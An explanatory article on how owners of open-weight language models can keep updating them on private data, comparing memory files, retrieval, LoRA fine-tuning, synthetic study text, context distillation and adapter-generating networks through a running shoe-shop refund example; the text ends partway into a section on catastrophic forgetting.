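# Continual learning in open-weight models: updating the weights on a firm's or a person's own data

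## What does it mean for a model you own to keep learning?

Continual learning is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep improving after its first training without losing what it could already do. Research on small neural networks treated it as a training problem, in which a network learns one task after another and the difficulty is retaining the earlier ones. IBM's *What is continual learning?* still defines it this way. The meaning has widened with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, defines it to include updates to the model itself, to the stored material around it, or to both, as long as they aim to improve later work and preserve useful earlier abilities.

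Anyone who has a copy of a model can make either kind of update. The better kind for a given piece of information depends on what the model stores and how training changes it.

### Weights and training

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine the model's output. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) describes them as the knowledge that the model encoded during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and the leading models now have more than a trillion, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines. The model receives text as tokens (words or parts of words), passes them through layers of multiplication and addition with its weights, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks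 a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

Training adjusts the numbers. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "Customers can return goods within 14 days". The training program gives the model the words up to "within" and looks at the probability that the model assigns to "14". If that probability is 5%, the error, or loss, is −ln(0.05), about 3.0; at 90% it would be about 0.1. The program then calculates for each weight which way a small change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

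w_new = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, the fraction is its slope with respect to that weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model. Training on the sentence about returns changes many weights that the model also uses for other sentences, which is why new training can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills.

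When people use a finished model, it runs only the forward calculation, without computing a loss or changing its weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, describe modern language models as "typically static after deployment". During a conversation, the model can still make good use of what is in its context window, the text it can read at once when it answers. But the essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* points out that nothing connects the context window to the weights, and compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. A user who explained a project yesterday must explain it again today, unless software saved notes.

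A provider may collect conversations and train a later version on them, but this is a separate process that the user neither starts nor controls. Providers also have practical reasons not to do it continuously. Retraining after every session would be too expensive, and training on a few recent interactions tends to weaken a model's general abilities. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) cites this loss as a reason many developers leave the weights alone. Giving each user different weights would also make serving less efficient, because a provider can process many users' requests together when they share one set of weights.

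### Who holds the weights

Most people use lab-served models, which the developer runs on its own machines and users reach over the internet without access to the weights. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples, and places open-weight models between these closed systems and fully open-source ones. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

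"Open source" is a stricter label, although people often use it for any downloadable model. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and information about the training data. Young writes that the definition includes the training data as a key element, but the organisation itself says developers must share only the data they legally can and describe the rest in detail. Its volunteers found that Pythia and OLMo met the definition, while Llama 2 and Mixtral did not.

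An owner who continues training a model without its original training data cannot mix those examples in to preserve what the model learned from them. *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* goes further and argues that open weights offer few of the advantages of open source, since users can run and further train such a model but cannot inspect or rebuild the whole of it. This is a fair objection to calling these models open source, but a weaker objection to using them for continual learning, because downloaded weights permit further training.

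Open weights let a model's owner keep training it on private data. The owner can run both the training and the finished model inside its own network, so contracts or customer emails never reach another company's servers. The owner also decides when to update, and can teach the model things that would be wrong for anyone else. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, a co-founder of the start-up Engram, said that much of what people want a model to learn is private or even conflicting, because companies do the same task differently. For example, two shops with different return policies can each train their own copy, while a single shared model would need text in every conversation identifying the shop.

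The other large difference is control over when a model is withdrawn. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone after the US Commerce Department barred it from giving foreign nationals access, as Kahn (2026) reported. It had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Such outages are rare, but providers routinely retire models. In its withdrawal schedule, *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and warns that a preview model may get only about two weeks.

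OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for October 23, 2026, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers can't start new training jobs. Customers can keep using fine-tuned versions of other base models until OpenAI retires them. So customers can train a lab-served model on their own data, but they never hold the resulting model. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user asked what would happen to a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained to play a consistent character because prompts and retrieved text had not been enough.

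A downloaded copy has none of these expiry dates, but it also gets no repairs from the supplier. The owner must find the hardware and comply with the licence, which for some models restricts commercial use. The commercial case for owning a model also comes in part from people with a financial interest in it. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI usage that US enterprises buy through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models.

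### Four routes for new information

Suppose an online shoe shop runs its assistant on an open-weight model. Last spring the shop trained it on old customer emails, in which staff wrote hundreds of times that the refund period was 30 days. On Monday the shop cuts the period to 14 days for new orders. Earlier orders keep the old terms, so the assistant has to learn that the refund period depends on the order date, not just replace 30 with 14.

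The quickest remedy is a memory file, which stores notes as text outside the model for software to place in the context window later. The manager adds a line with the new period and its starting date, and the next conversation includes it. Coding assistants already work this way, with instruction files that the software loads at the start of each session. Compaction is a similar method, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long for the context window and continues from the summary. A summary can keep "14 days" but drop "for orders from Monday", and then the assistant refuses refunds that the shop owes on earlier orders. Neither method changes the weights, so any conversation that starts without the note is liable to produce the old answer of 30 days.

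With retrieval, software searches a store of documents for each question and gives the model the passages it finds. When the shop replaces its policy page in the store, the assistant reads the new one as soon as the search index includes it. The store can hold far more than a context window can, but its contents may include last year's policy, a staff handbook and forty emails that all mention 30 days. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how stale documents come to dominate the results and low-quality entries accumulate as the store grows, so an external memory needs an active way of forgetting. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists similar failures of unmanaged stores, including memories of old tasks harming performance on new ones.

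Periodic retraining puts the information into the weights. The shop collects data for weeks or months, trains a new version and releases it. For the refund rule, someone has to write or select examples with the new period, include some about older orders, and remove the misleading emails from the training set. The assistant keeps answering 30 until the release, after which it can give the right answer without looking anything up. For narrow tasks with plenty of examples, O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, regard retraining when the data shift as engineering, no longer research. They work for Baseten, which sells the infrastructure for such models.

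Online adaptation also changes the weights, but it does so frequently, using data that arrive while the model is in use. The manager corrects a wrong reply on Monday morning, a training program turns the correction into a small update, and the assistant answers differently within minutes. Engineers at Baseten say they want updates this fast, and explored merging very small updates into a model on the same processors that were serving it, instead of waiting for an overnight run. This is difficult because a single correction leaves a lot unspecified, such as whether 14 days also applies to exchanges, faulty shoes or last week's orders. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls updates with very few training steps and little computing power important but underexplored, even though a deployed system would have to learn under roughly those conditions.

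| Route | What changes | When it takes effect | Cost per question | Correcting an error | Deleting information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file and compaction | Text in the context window | Next conversation or next turn | The model reads the notes each time | Edit the line | Delete the line and any summary that repeats it |
| Retrieval | Documents in a store | Once the index includes the document | A search, plus reading the passages | Replace the document and retire old versions | Delete the document, its copies and its index entry |
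| Periodic retraining | Weights, in a new version | At the next release, after weeks or months | No added text to read; training is a separate cost | Write new examples and train again | Hard: train again without the data |
| Online adaptation | Weights, in small steps | Minutes to hours | No added text to read, but frequent training | Make another update or restore an earlier version | Hard: later updates build on the one at issue |

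The comparison in the cost column depends on how heavily the model is used and which costs are counted. An assistant that reads a 2,000-token memory file for each of 10,000 questions a day reads 20 million tokens of notes daily. Dan Biderman, Engram's other co-founder, told Sequoia Capital that knowledge in the weights can cut the number of tokens a hundredfold, since the model need not search and reread. That is a vendor's estimate for favourable cases, and it leaves out training. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) uses a better method, which counts the upkeep of each approach, including searches for retrieval, rewriting for summaries, and training steps for updates to the weights.

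The refund period is better kept in text than in the weights. The rule is short, it may change again next season, and a mistake costs money the same day. Biderman conceded that facts that change all the time are hard to imprint on weights. An owner can also combine the two methods. The shop might reasonably keep the number in a document and train the model to check that document before it promises anything.

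### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Both routes that change weights rely on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The downloaded model the owner starts from is called the base model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It takes a lot of memory because the computer must hold the weights and the slopes and running averages that guide each training step, often at higher numerical precision. Thinking Machines says it usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

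Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method that has made fine-tuning affordable for smaller owners. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the owner chooses and keeps small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original number.

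The product BA is again a full table of 4,096 by 4,096, so it can alter every entry of W, but its columns can't vary independently, because they are all mixtures of the same 16 patterns. Hu and colleagues reasoned that adapting a trained model to a task needs only a few such patterns, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product is zero at first and the model behaves exactly like its base until the first step. The software also multiplies BA by a constant to control the strength of the correction.

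A LoRA adapter consists of all the pairs of thin matrices, one pair for each place in the model where the owner applies them. For GPT-3, using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices shrank the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. The owner can add BA into W permanently, which causes no delay when the model runs, or keep the adapter separate. Separate adapters suit a firm with several departments, because current serving software can hold many of them in memory beside one base model and apply a different one to each request.

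Thinking Machines tested whether LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights called an adapter, learns as well as full fine-tuning. It compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, they learned equally well as long as the adapter covered all the layers and LoRA's learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. When the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, LoRA learned more slowly.

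Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a score for each attempt guides the training, needed very little capacity. In one experiment described in the article, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit of information per attempt, yield 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights. By this arithmetic, a shop's corrections should fit comfortably, but a large firm's whole archive might not. However, these experiments trained each adapter in a single run, so they don't show how well an adapter works when a new batch of data arrives every week.

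*Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's account in Transformer, likens an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. Like the note, an adapter can be removed without changing the original. But an adapter can't be read the way a note can, so nobody can find what it learned about refunds among 131,072 numbers and delete it.

### The update loop

An owner who trains more than once needs a routine. The shop first gathers new policies, conversations and staff corrections to the assistant's replies. Much of this should never be used for training. "Refund this customer even though she is late" applies to one case, but a model trained on every correction will learn it as a rule. Next, the shop turns what remains into training data, such as questions paired with good answers, because a raw policy page gives the model little practice in using the policy. It then trains the model, usually by updating an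 adapter and leaving the base model fixed.

The shop has to check that the new version has learned the new material without getting worse at anything else. It asks about refunds in wordings that were not in the training data, and about warranties, delivery and anything else that worked before, then compares the answers with those of the version in service. If the results hold up, the shop can send a small share of customers to the new version first. If something breaks, it rolls back, though this does not undo promises the faulty version has already emailed to customers. O'Neill and Partridge count such versioning, side-by-side trials and rollback among the basic infrastructure for firms that run many specialised models. With a separate adapter, rolling back means loading the previous file. With a merged one, the owner can subtract BA, but keeping an untouched copy of the base model is safer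 because rounding can leave small differences.

The training data and the tests are more useful in the long run than the adapter, because an adapter fits only the base model it was trained on. When a better base model comes out, the shop needs its examples to train a new adapter and its tests to check whether switching helped. Online adaptation goes through the same loop in minutes, which leaves less time for selecting and testing.

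### Facts, styles and skills

The test of an update depends on what the owner wanted the model to learn. If the owner wanted to teach it a fact, such as the 14-day refund period, the model should give the new answer instead of the old one, even when a customer asks in unfamiliar words. One reply isn't enough to show that the model has learned a style, such as the shop's habit of apologising once and then offering a solution, because the style has to appear in every reply. The forum user who wanted a consistent character was trying to teach a style, and found that written instructions did not keep the character consistent.

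A skill is the ability to do something in cases that weren't in the training data. Here, it might be deciding whether a refund is owed to a customer who ordered the shoes on the Saturday before the change, received them on Wednesday and complained three weeks later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* draws a related distinction between episodic memory (what happened in a particular case), semantic memory (general knowledge) and procedural memory (how to do things), and allows each to be stored in either text or weights.

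Lin doubts that facts can always be separated from skills, with the facts kept in documents and the skills in the weights. She said in the interview that models stripped of their facts behave unnaturally, and that a model doesn't get far in its reasoning if it must look up every basic fact before the next step. Biderman said the hard part of the work is deciding what a model should internalise and what it can leave outside. In the refund case, for example, the number 14 can stay in a file, but the model must already have learned something about how the shop handles returns in order to check the file and use the order date to choose the right number.

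## How is a document or a conversation turned into a weight update?

Training makes some text more probable, so an owner who wants a model to learn a document has to choose the text to train on. The document itself is often a poor choice. Suppose the shoe shop's new policy page reads: "Customers may return orders placed from Monday 1 June within 14 days. Orders placed before 1 June keep the 30-day period." A model can learn to recite these two sentences and still tell a customer the wrong return period.

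Researchers have tried to close this gap by writing more varied training text, by training the model to answer as if it were reading the document, and by building a second network that produces the weight update directly.

### Continued training on the raw text

The simplest method is to continue the model's original training on the new documents, with the same next-token loss. It needs only the documents. For the shop, the model trains on the policy page itself, repeated several times.

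This training lowers the loss on "14" after the exact words "placed from Monday 1 June within". But a customer who asks "I bought boots last Tuesday, can I still send them back?" uses none of those words. Models also often fail to say what B is after training on "A is B", a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. So a model that learned the return period for orders placed from 1 June may fail to say which orders have a 14-day return period.

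Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, estimate that a model needs to see a fact presented in hundreds to thousands of different ways to learn it. The web supplies that variety for well-known facts, but a company's refund rule may appear on only one page. They trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and tested it with 4,609 four-option questions that it had to answer without seeing the texts. The model scored 39.49% before this training and lower after four passes through the raw texts, mixed with some general web text. Yang and colleagues suspect that the narrow material harmed the model's general English and that one wording per fact taught it little it could use, but the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

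Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, found a clearer case of memorising without learning. They attached a small set of numbers to a fixed model and trained only those numbers to predict the text of company filings. The model could then reproduce the filings almost perfectly, but it did badly on questions that required reasoning about them or combining parts of them.

### Writing study material

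A language model can write the missing variety. The owner gives it the document and asks for many new texts based on it, then trains on those. From the refund rule, the shop could make items such as these:

- **Paraphrase:** "For anything bought from 1 June onwards, returns close after two weeks. Earlier purchases still have 30 days."
- **Question and answer:** "Which orders have a 14-day return period? Those placed on or after 1 June."
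- **Consequence:** "Ana ordered on Saturday 30 May, received her shoes on Wednesday 3 June and wrote to us on 20 June. Her order predates the change, so she can still return them. Had she ordered two days later, she would be too late."
- **Link to another rule:** "A pre-order counts as placed on the day of payment, so a pre-order paid for in May has the 30-day period even if the shoes ship in July."

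Paraphrases are the easiest to produce, but adding more soon brings little improvement. Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens of them because accuracy was rising so slowly. Their own method, EntiGraph, produces more variety. A model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes about how each pair, and some groups of three, relate to each other in that document. Twenty concepts give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short text yields a lot of material.

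EntiGraph used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many. Training on the expanded set raised Llama's accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22%. The untrained model scored 60.35% when it could retrieve passages from the original texts, so training achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval. Combining training with retrieval raised accuracy to 62.60%, only about two points above retrieval alone.

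The new texts contain no new facts. Yang and colleagues model the process as a network in which one sentence connects A to B and another connects B to C. The synthetic text states the connection from A to C, which a language model trained on the two separate sentences may never make. In this network, accuracy can't exceed what follows from the source. If the policy page doesn't include a time limit for exchanges, more study material can't settle whether the 14-day limit applies to them, although the writing model may generate an unsupported answer. EntiGraph reduces such errors by keeping the source document in the writing model's prompt, but the shop should still check a sample because training would instill false items as well as true ones.

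In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the model also proposes strategies for learning each particular document, such as putting events on a timeline. A separate prompt then applies each strategy to the document, and the outputs become training data. In a task-specific version, the model first generates questions that might come up in, say, a trivia competition, then proposes strategies for that kind of question. For the refund rule, a strategy might be to place ten imaginary customers on a timeline around 1 June and work out the last return date for each.

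Lin and colleagues compared training texts by training Llama 3.1 8B on them, and generated roughly 4 billion words with each synthetic method. SimpleWikiQA contains 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench contains 10,231 questions about company filings.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.42% | 6.00% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.92% | 10.49% |
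| Paraphrases | 25.74% | 17.64% |
| Questions and answers | 47.87% | 17.16% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.33% | 26.83% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.25% | 25.16% |
| None, but the right document in the context window | 65.85% | 44.36% |

For obscure facts, the trained model did as well from memory as the untrained model did when given the right document. It fell far behind on the financial questions, many of which need calculation or reasoning as well as recall. A larger Llama model given the right document scored 90.55% on the obscure facts and 57.43% on the financial questions, so an owner who can run a stronger model and find the right document will get better answers by doing so.

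The question-and-answer texts covered slightly more of the test answers than the Active Reading texts but still produced a weaker model, so answer coverage doesn't explain Active Reading's advantage. Lin and colleagues think variety is the more likely reason, since the Active Reading texts repeated each other's phrases less. They also found that the 8-billion-weight model learned slightly less from study material written by a 70-billion-weight model than from material it wrote itself (62.26% against 66.25%). An owner of private documents can therefore generate the material on the same machine as the model instead of sending them to an outside service.

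The method becomes harder to use as the collection grows. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, recall of the original ones fell substantially. A much higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored recall. They used both changes to train a model on a trillion tokens of Wikipedia study material. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Llama model fifty times its size. The new model's score on a programming test fell from 48.0% to 39.4%.

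### Context distillation

Study material still trains the model on one fixed sequence of words at a time. Context distillation gives it more to learn from. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In context distillation, both usually start as the same model, but only the teacher has the document in its context window. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can teach itself this way because, with extra information, it can sometimes judge an answer better than it could write one unaided.

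For the refund rule, a training item consists of the policy page and a question, such as "I bought boots on 10 June. How long do I have to return them?" Suppose that the answer has reached the words "You can return them within", and that only two next tokens are possible, "14" and "30". The teacher, with the page in its prompt, gives 14 a probability of 99%. The student remembers last spring's emails and gives each token 50%. The loss measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

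KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × ln( P(token) / Q(token) )

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. The order of P and Q matters. In forward KL, P is the teacher and Q is the student, and reverse KL swaps them.

| Customer's question | Teacher: 14 / 30 | Student: 14 / 30 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no order date | 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Gives 10 June as the order date | 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

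The forward value in the top row is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or −0.342 + 1.956. The large second term comes from 30, to which the student gives a probability of only 0.01. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives a very low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight instead, so it is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher, such as the old refund period for a June order.

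A small student often can't match its teacher exactly. Training with forward KL then tends to spread the student's probability over all the answers the teacher might give, including some poor ones, while reverse KL tends to concentrate it on the teacher's most likely answers. Reverse KL is good at removing the old answer of 30, but it also penalizes a student less than forward KL does for answering 14 regardless of the order date.

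### Who writes the answers

The owner also has to choose which model writes the answers on which the two are compared. In the older, off-policy form, the teacher writes the answers in advance and the student trains on them. But in use, the student has to continue from its own words, including mistakes that never occur in the teacher's answers.

On-policy training uses answers that the student has just produced. The student answers the question about the boots without the policy page and writes "You can return them within 30 days." The teacher then reads the page, the question and this answer, and gives its own probabilities at every token. The two models largely agree up to "within". At the next token the teacher strongly prefers 14, so the loss is high there and the update moves the student towards 14. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*,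 use this loss:

L = average of (1/|y|) × Σ_t KL( student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) )

Here x is the question, c the document or instructions given only to the teacher, y the student's answer, |y| its length in tokens, and y_<t the part of the answer before token t. The average is over many questions and answers. To save computation, the program compares only the 256 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability at each position.

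Ye and colleagues also used the method to learn from experience, which is closer to learning from a conversation than from a document. A model attempted 30 problems and, after each one, wrote down general lessons without being told whether its answer was right. The list of lessons then became c. On a set of maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 75.1% with no experience in its prompt, 70.5% with the raw records of earlier attempts, and 77.4% with the lessons. A shop that wants to learn from a long customer chat should probably first reduce it to a lesson such as "Ask for the order date before quoting a refund period." *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) builds on the same loss.

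On the maths test, training with the teacher's fixed answers raised accuracy from 75.0% to 78.5%, and on-policy training raised it to 79.7%. The difference was larger when a 3-billion-weight Llama model learned a set of medical instructions; fixed answers raised its score from 59.4% to 71.0%, and on-policy training raised it to 76.3%. On a safety task with the same model, the two methods scored almost the same, at 83.3% and 83.1%.

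In the maths and game experiments, Ye and colleagues saved the model every two steps and kept the version with the best test score, so an owner should expect worse results on new questions. Their on-policy method also used reverse KL while the fixed-answer method used forward KL, so part of the gain could come from the divergence. The divergence can be chosen separately from who produces the answer. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) uses forward KL in both losses and changes only who produces the answer.

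The teacher should stay fixed during training. When Ye and colleagues let the teacher change along with the student, accuracy on the box-pushing game Sokoban was 18.8%, compared with 53.9% when the teacher was frozen. Training with the changing teacher also sometimes failed completely. An owner who trains a LoRA adapter can get a frozen teacher with little extra memory by running the base model with the adapter switched off.

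### Cartridges: a trained prefix

When a model reads a prompt, its attention layers calculate a key and a value for every token. These are two lists of numbers that the model uses to find and draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The software keeps them in memory in the key-value (KV) cache, which grows with the length of the text. In an example from Eyuboglu and colleagues, a 70-billion-weight Llama model needs an 84-gigabyte cache to answer one question about a 128,000-token document.

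A Cartridge is a much smaller set of keys and values that the owner trains in advance and loads in place of the document. The model's weights stay fixed, so this isn't strictly a weight update, but the training works in the same way. It starts from the keys and values of the document's opening tokens and proceeds as follows:

1. The program takes a piece of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long.
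2. It picks one of five general kinds of prompt, which ask for a question, a summary, a reorganisation of the material, a practical use or something creative.
3. The model writes a message about the piece and then answers it, with the piece in its context window.
4. Training adjusts the Cartridge, using forward KL, until the model with the Cartridge gives nearly the same probabilities as the model with the piece.

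This might turn the page with the refund rule into a question about Ana's order, a table of return dates and a rhyme for the shop's staff. A Cartridge makes more sense for the shop's whole handbook than for one rule, because it saves memory each time someone asks about a long text. On collections of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, Cartridges matched the quality of reading the text directly while using 38.6 times less memory on average, and one machine could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second.

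Eyuboglu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same material. As the adapters grew, accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to the documents, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With Cartridges of similar size, it fell only to 54.3%. The researchers also loaded Cartridges for two companies' annual reports side by side and got answers that drew on both, without training them together. But when a document changes, the owner has to retrain its Cartridge.

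Eyuboglu and Jessy Lin, who led the Active Reading work, are now among the founders of Engram, and they still give their models documents to consult. A company profile, AI Engineer's *Engram*, describes research with the legal AI company Harvey that combines knowledge in the model's parameters with structured notes and document search.

### A network that writes the adapter

Every method described so far trains again for each new document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) does most of the training once, in advance. It uses a second network, with 309 million weights, that turns a document into a LoRA adapter. This network was trained on about 3.2 million passages with questions. It produced an adapter for each passage, and training adjusted its weights so that the base model with that adapter answered much as it would with the passage in its prompt.

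To add a document, the owner runs it through the base model. The second network takes the base model's activations at each layer and produces the thin matrices A and B at rank 8. It processes a long document in chunks and stacks the results, so five chunks give an adapter of rank 40. The shop supplies only the policy page and doesn't have to write any questions or answers.

On short passages from SQuAD, a reading test, a 2-billion-weight Gemma model with the generated adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. In a smaller comparison on 100 SQuAD examples, the generated adapters reached 86.6% of that score, while ordinary context distillation with 100 generated questions per passage reached 65.0%. On long documents, the adapters reached about 85% of the full-text score on one test, but only about half on two others.

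The adapters can also interfere with questions on other subjects. Charakorn and colleagues made one from the single sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked the SQuAD questions without their passages. The adapter lowered the base model's score from 0.201 to 0.096. The researchers suspect that the second network learned to treat every question as being about the document, because its training included no other kind. Until this is fixed, the shop would do better to attach the refund adapter only when a customer asks about returns.

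*Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter and no document in the context window, the model predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. However, it received the correct preceding text at every step, and many tokens are easy to guess from grammar alone. A detail such as a refund period can't be guessed that way, so this figure doesn't show how often the model would get one right. The network has not yet been tested on real tasks.

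### Compiled memory for personal histories

A person's conversations are harder to turn into a weight update than a policy page because their order matters. A user may mention an allergy in March, ask for fish recipes in May and become a vegetarian in July. After the update, the assistant has to account for the allergy, stop suggesting fish and track which statement came last.

*DPPM* (Dual-Path Parametric Memory; Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds this ability to Doc-to-LoRA. It splits a user's history into chronological segments, and Doc-to-LoRA's network turns each into a list of numbers. One path takes a weighted average of these lists, so early statements contribute directly to the result. The other goes through the lists in order, predicts each new one from the numbers it has stored, and corrects those numbers by part of the error. DPPM then mixes the two results and turns them into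 a single adapter. Only this combining part, which has about 527,000 weights, needs training.

They tested it with Qwen3-4B on PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of questions about facts and preferences that users reveal over many conversations, and on PrefEval, which tests whether a model follows a preference stated up to 300 turns earlier.

| What the model had to work with | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval |
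|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.54% | 37.72% |
| Adapter straight from Doc-to-LoRA | 24.86% | 30.06% |
| Full history in the context window | 32.96% | 45.31% |
| Retrieval | 32.50% | 57.96% |
| Mem0, a system that extracts and updates notes | 30.46% | 75.49% |
| DPPM | 54.22% | 86.79% |
| A correct description of the user in the prompt | 61.08% | 93.52% |

DPPM beat every practical alternative in the table, while the adapter taken directly from Doc-to-LoRA did worse than no memory. But DPPM had an advantage over the text methods because its combining part was trained on questions from the same benchmarks, including 18,527 from PersonaMem-v2, and could learn what kind of answer scores well on each. In the bottom row, a correct note in the prompt still works better than the adapter. The small model had trouble getting such a note out of a long history, and a stronger model might do that better.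 Chen and colleagues tested DPPM only on models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

DPPM also made fewer mistakes about whose preferences were whose. On questions that test whether the model wrongly applies another person's details to the user, DPPM scored 50.23%, compared with 13.68% for an earlier method, RPMem. A score of 50% would still be a serious weakness in an assistant that a family shares.

### Time and hardware

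The reported times come from different models and amounts of text, so they give only a rough idea of how long an update takes. The H100, H200 and A800 are Nvidia data-centre processors.

| Method | Size of the update | Time and hardware | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Four passes through 1.3 million tokens | About 15 minutes on eight H100s, calculated from Yang and colleagues' training speed | Nightly batch, but little benefit |
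| EntiGraph | Two passes through 455 million tokens | About 41 hours on eight H100s, plus the writing | Occasional retraining |
| Active Reading | About 10.5 billion tokens | About 20 days at the same speed, less with better-tuned software | Occasional retraining |
| Context distillation, fixed answers | One short passage, 2-billion-weight model | 2 minutes with 20 questions, over 10 with 100, on one H200 | Nightly batch |
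| Context distillation, on-policy | 6,400 answers | Depends on answer length: at most 3.3 million tokens for the medical instructions, 105 million for maths | Nightly batch |
| Cartridge | One long document, 8-billion-weight model | About 30 minutes on eight H100s | Nightly batch |
| Doc-to-LoRA | One document, 2-billion-weight model | Under a second on one H200 | Immediate use |
| DPPM | One user's history, 4-billion-weight model | 46 milliseconds to compute an answer on one A800, after preparing the adapter | Use soon after a conversation |

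Training on a single rule takes much less compute than training on these collections. At EntiGraph's ratio, a 500-token policy page would become 175,000 tokens of training text, and two passes through them would take about a minute on Yang and colleagues' machine. A shop could easily do that overnight, and using a LoRA adapter would take less memory than their full fine-tuning did.

Memory can still be a problem for a small owner. Ordinary context distillation with generated questions took more than 40 gigabytes beyond what the model itself occupied, even for short passages and a 2-billion-weight model, because the program trained on many questions at once. Doc-to-LoRA took less than 2 gigabytes for the same passages. Its heavy computation comes earlier, in training the second network, which took 100,000 steps across eight processors. An owner can skip this training if someone has already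 published a network for their base model. Each network works only with the base model it was trained for, so an owner who switches to a newer one may have to wait for someone to train another network.

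## Why does new learning damage old knowledge, and what limits the damage?

A language model uses many of the same weights to answer questions about refunds, conjugate French verbs and do arithmetic. When it is trained on a new refund policy, the loss measures only its errors on that text, so training can ruin its French and arithmetic while the loss keeps falling. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in small neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference.

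### A model with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

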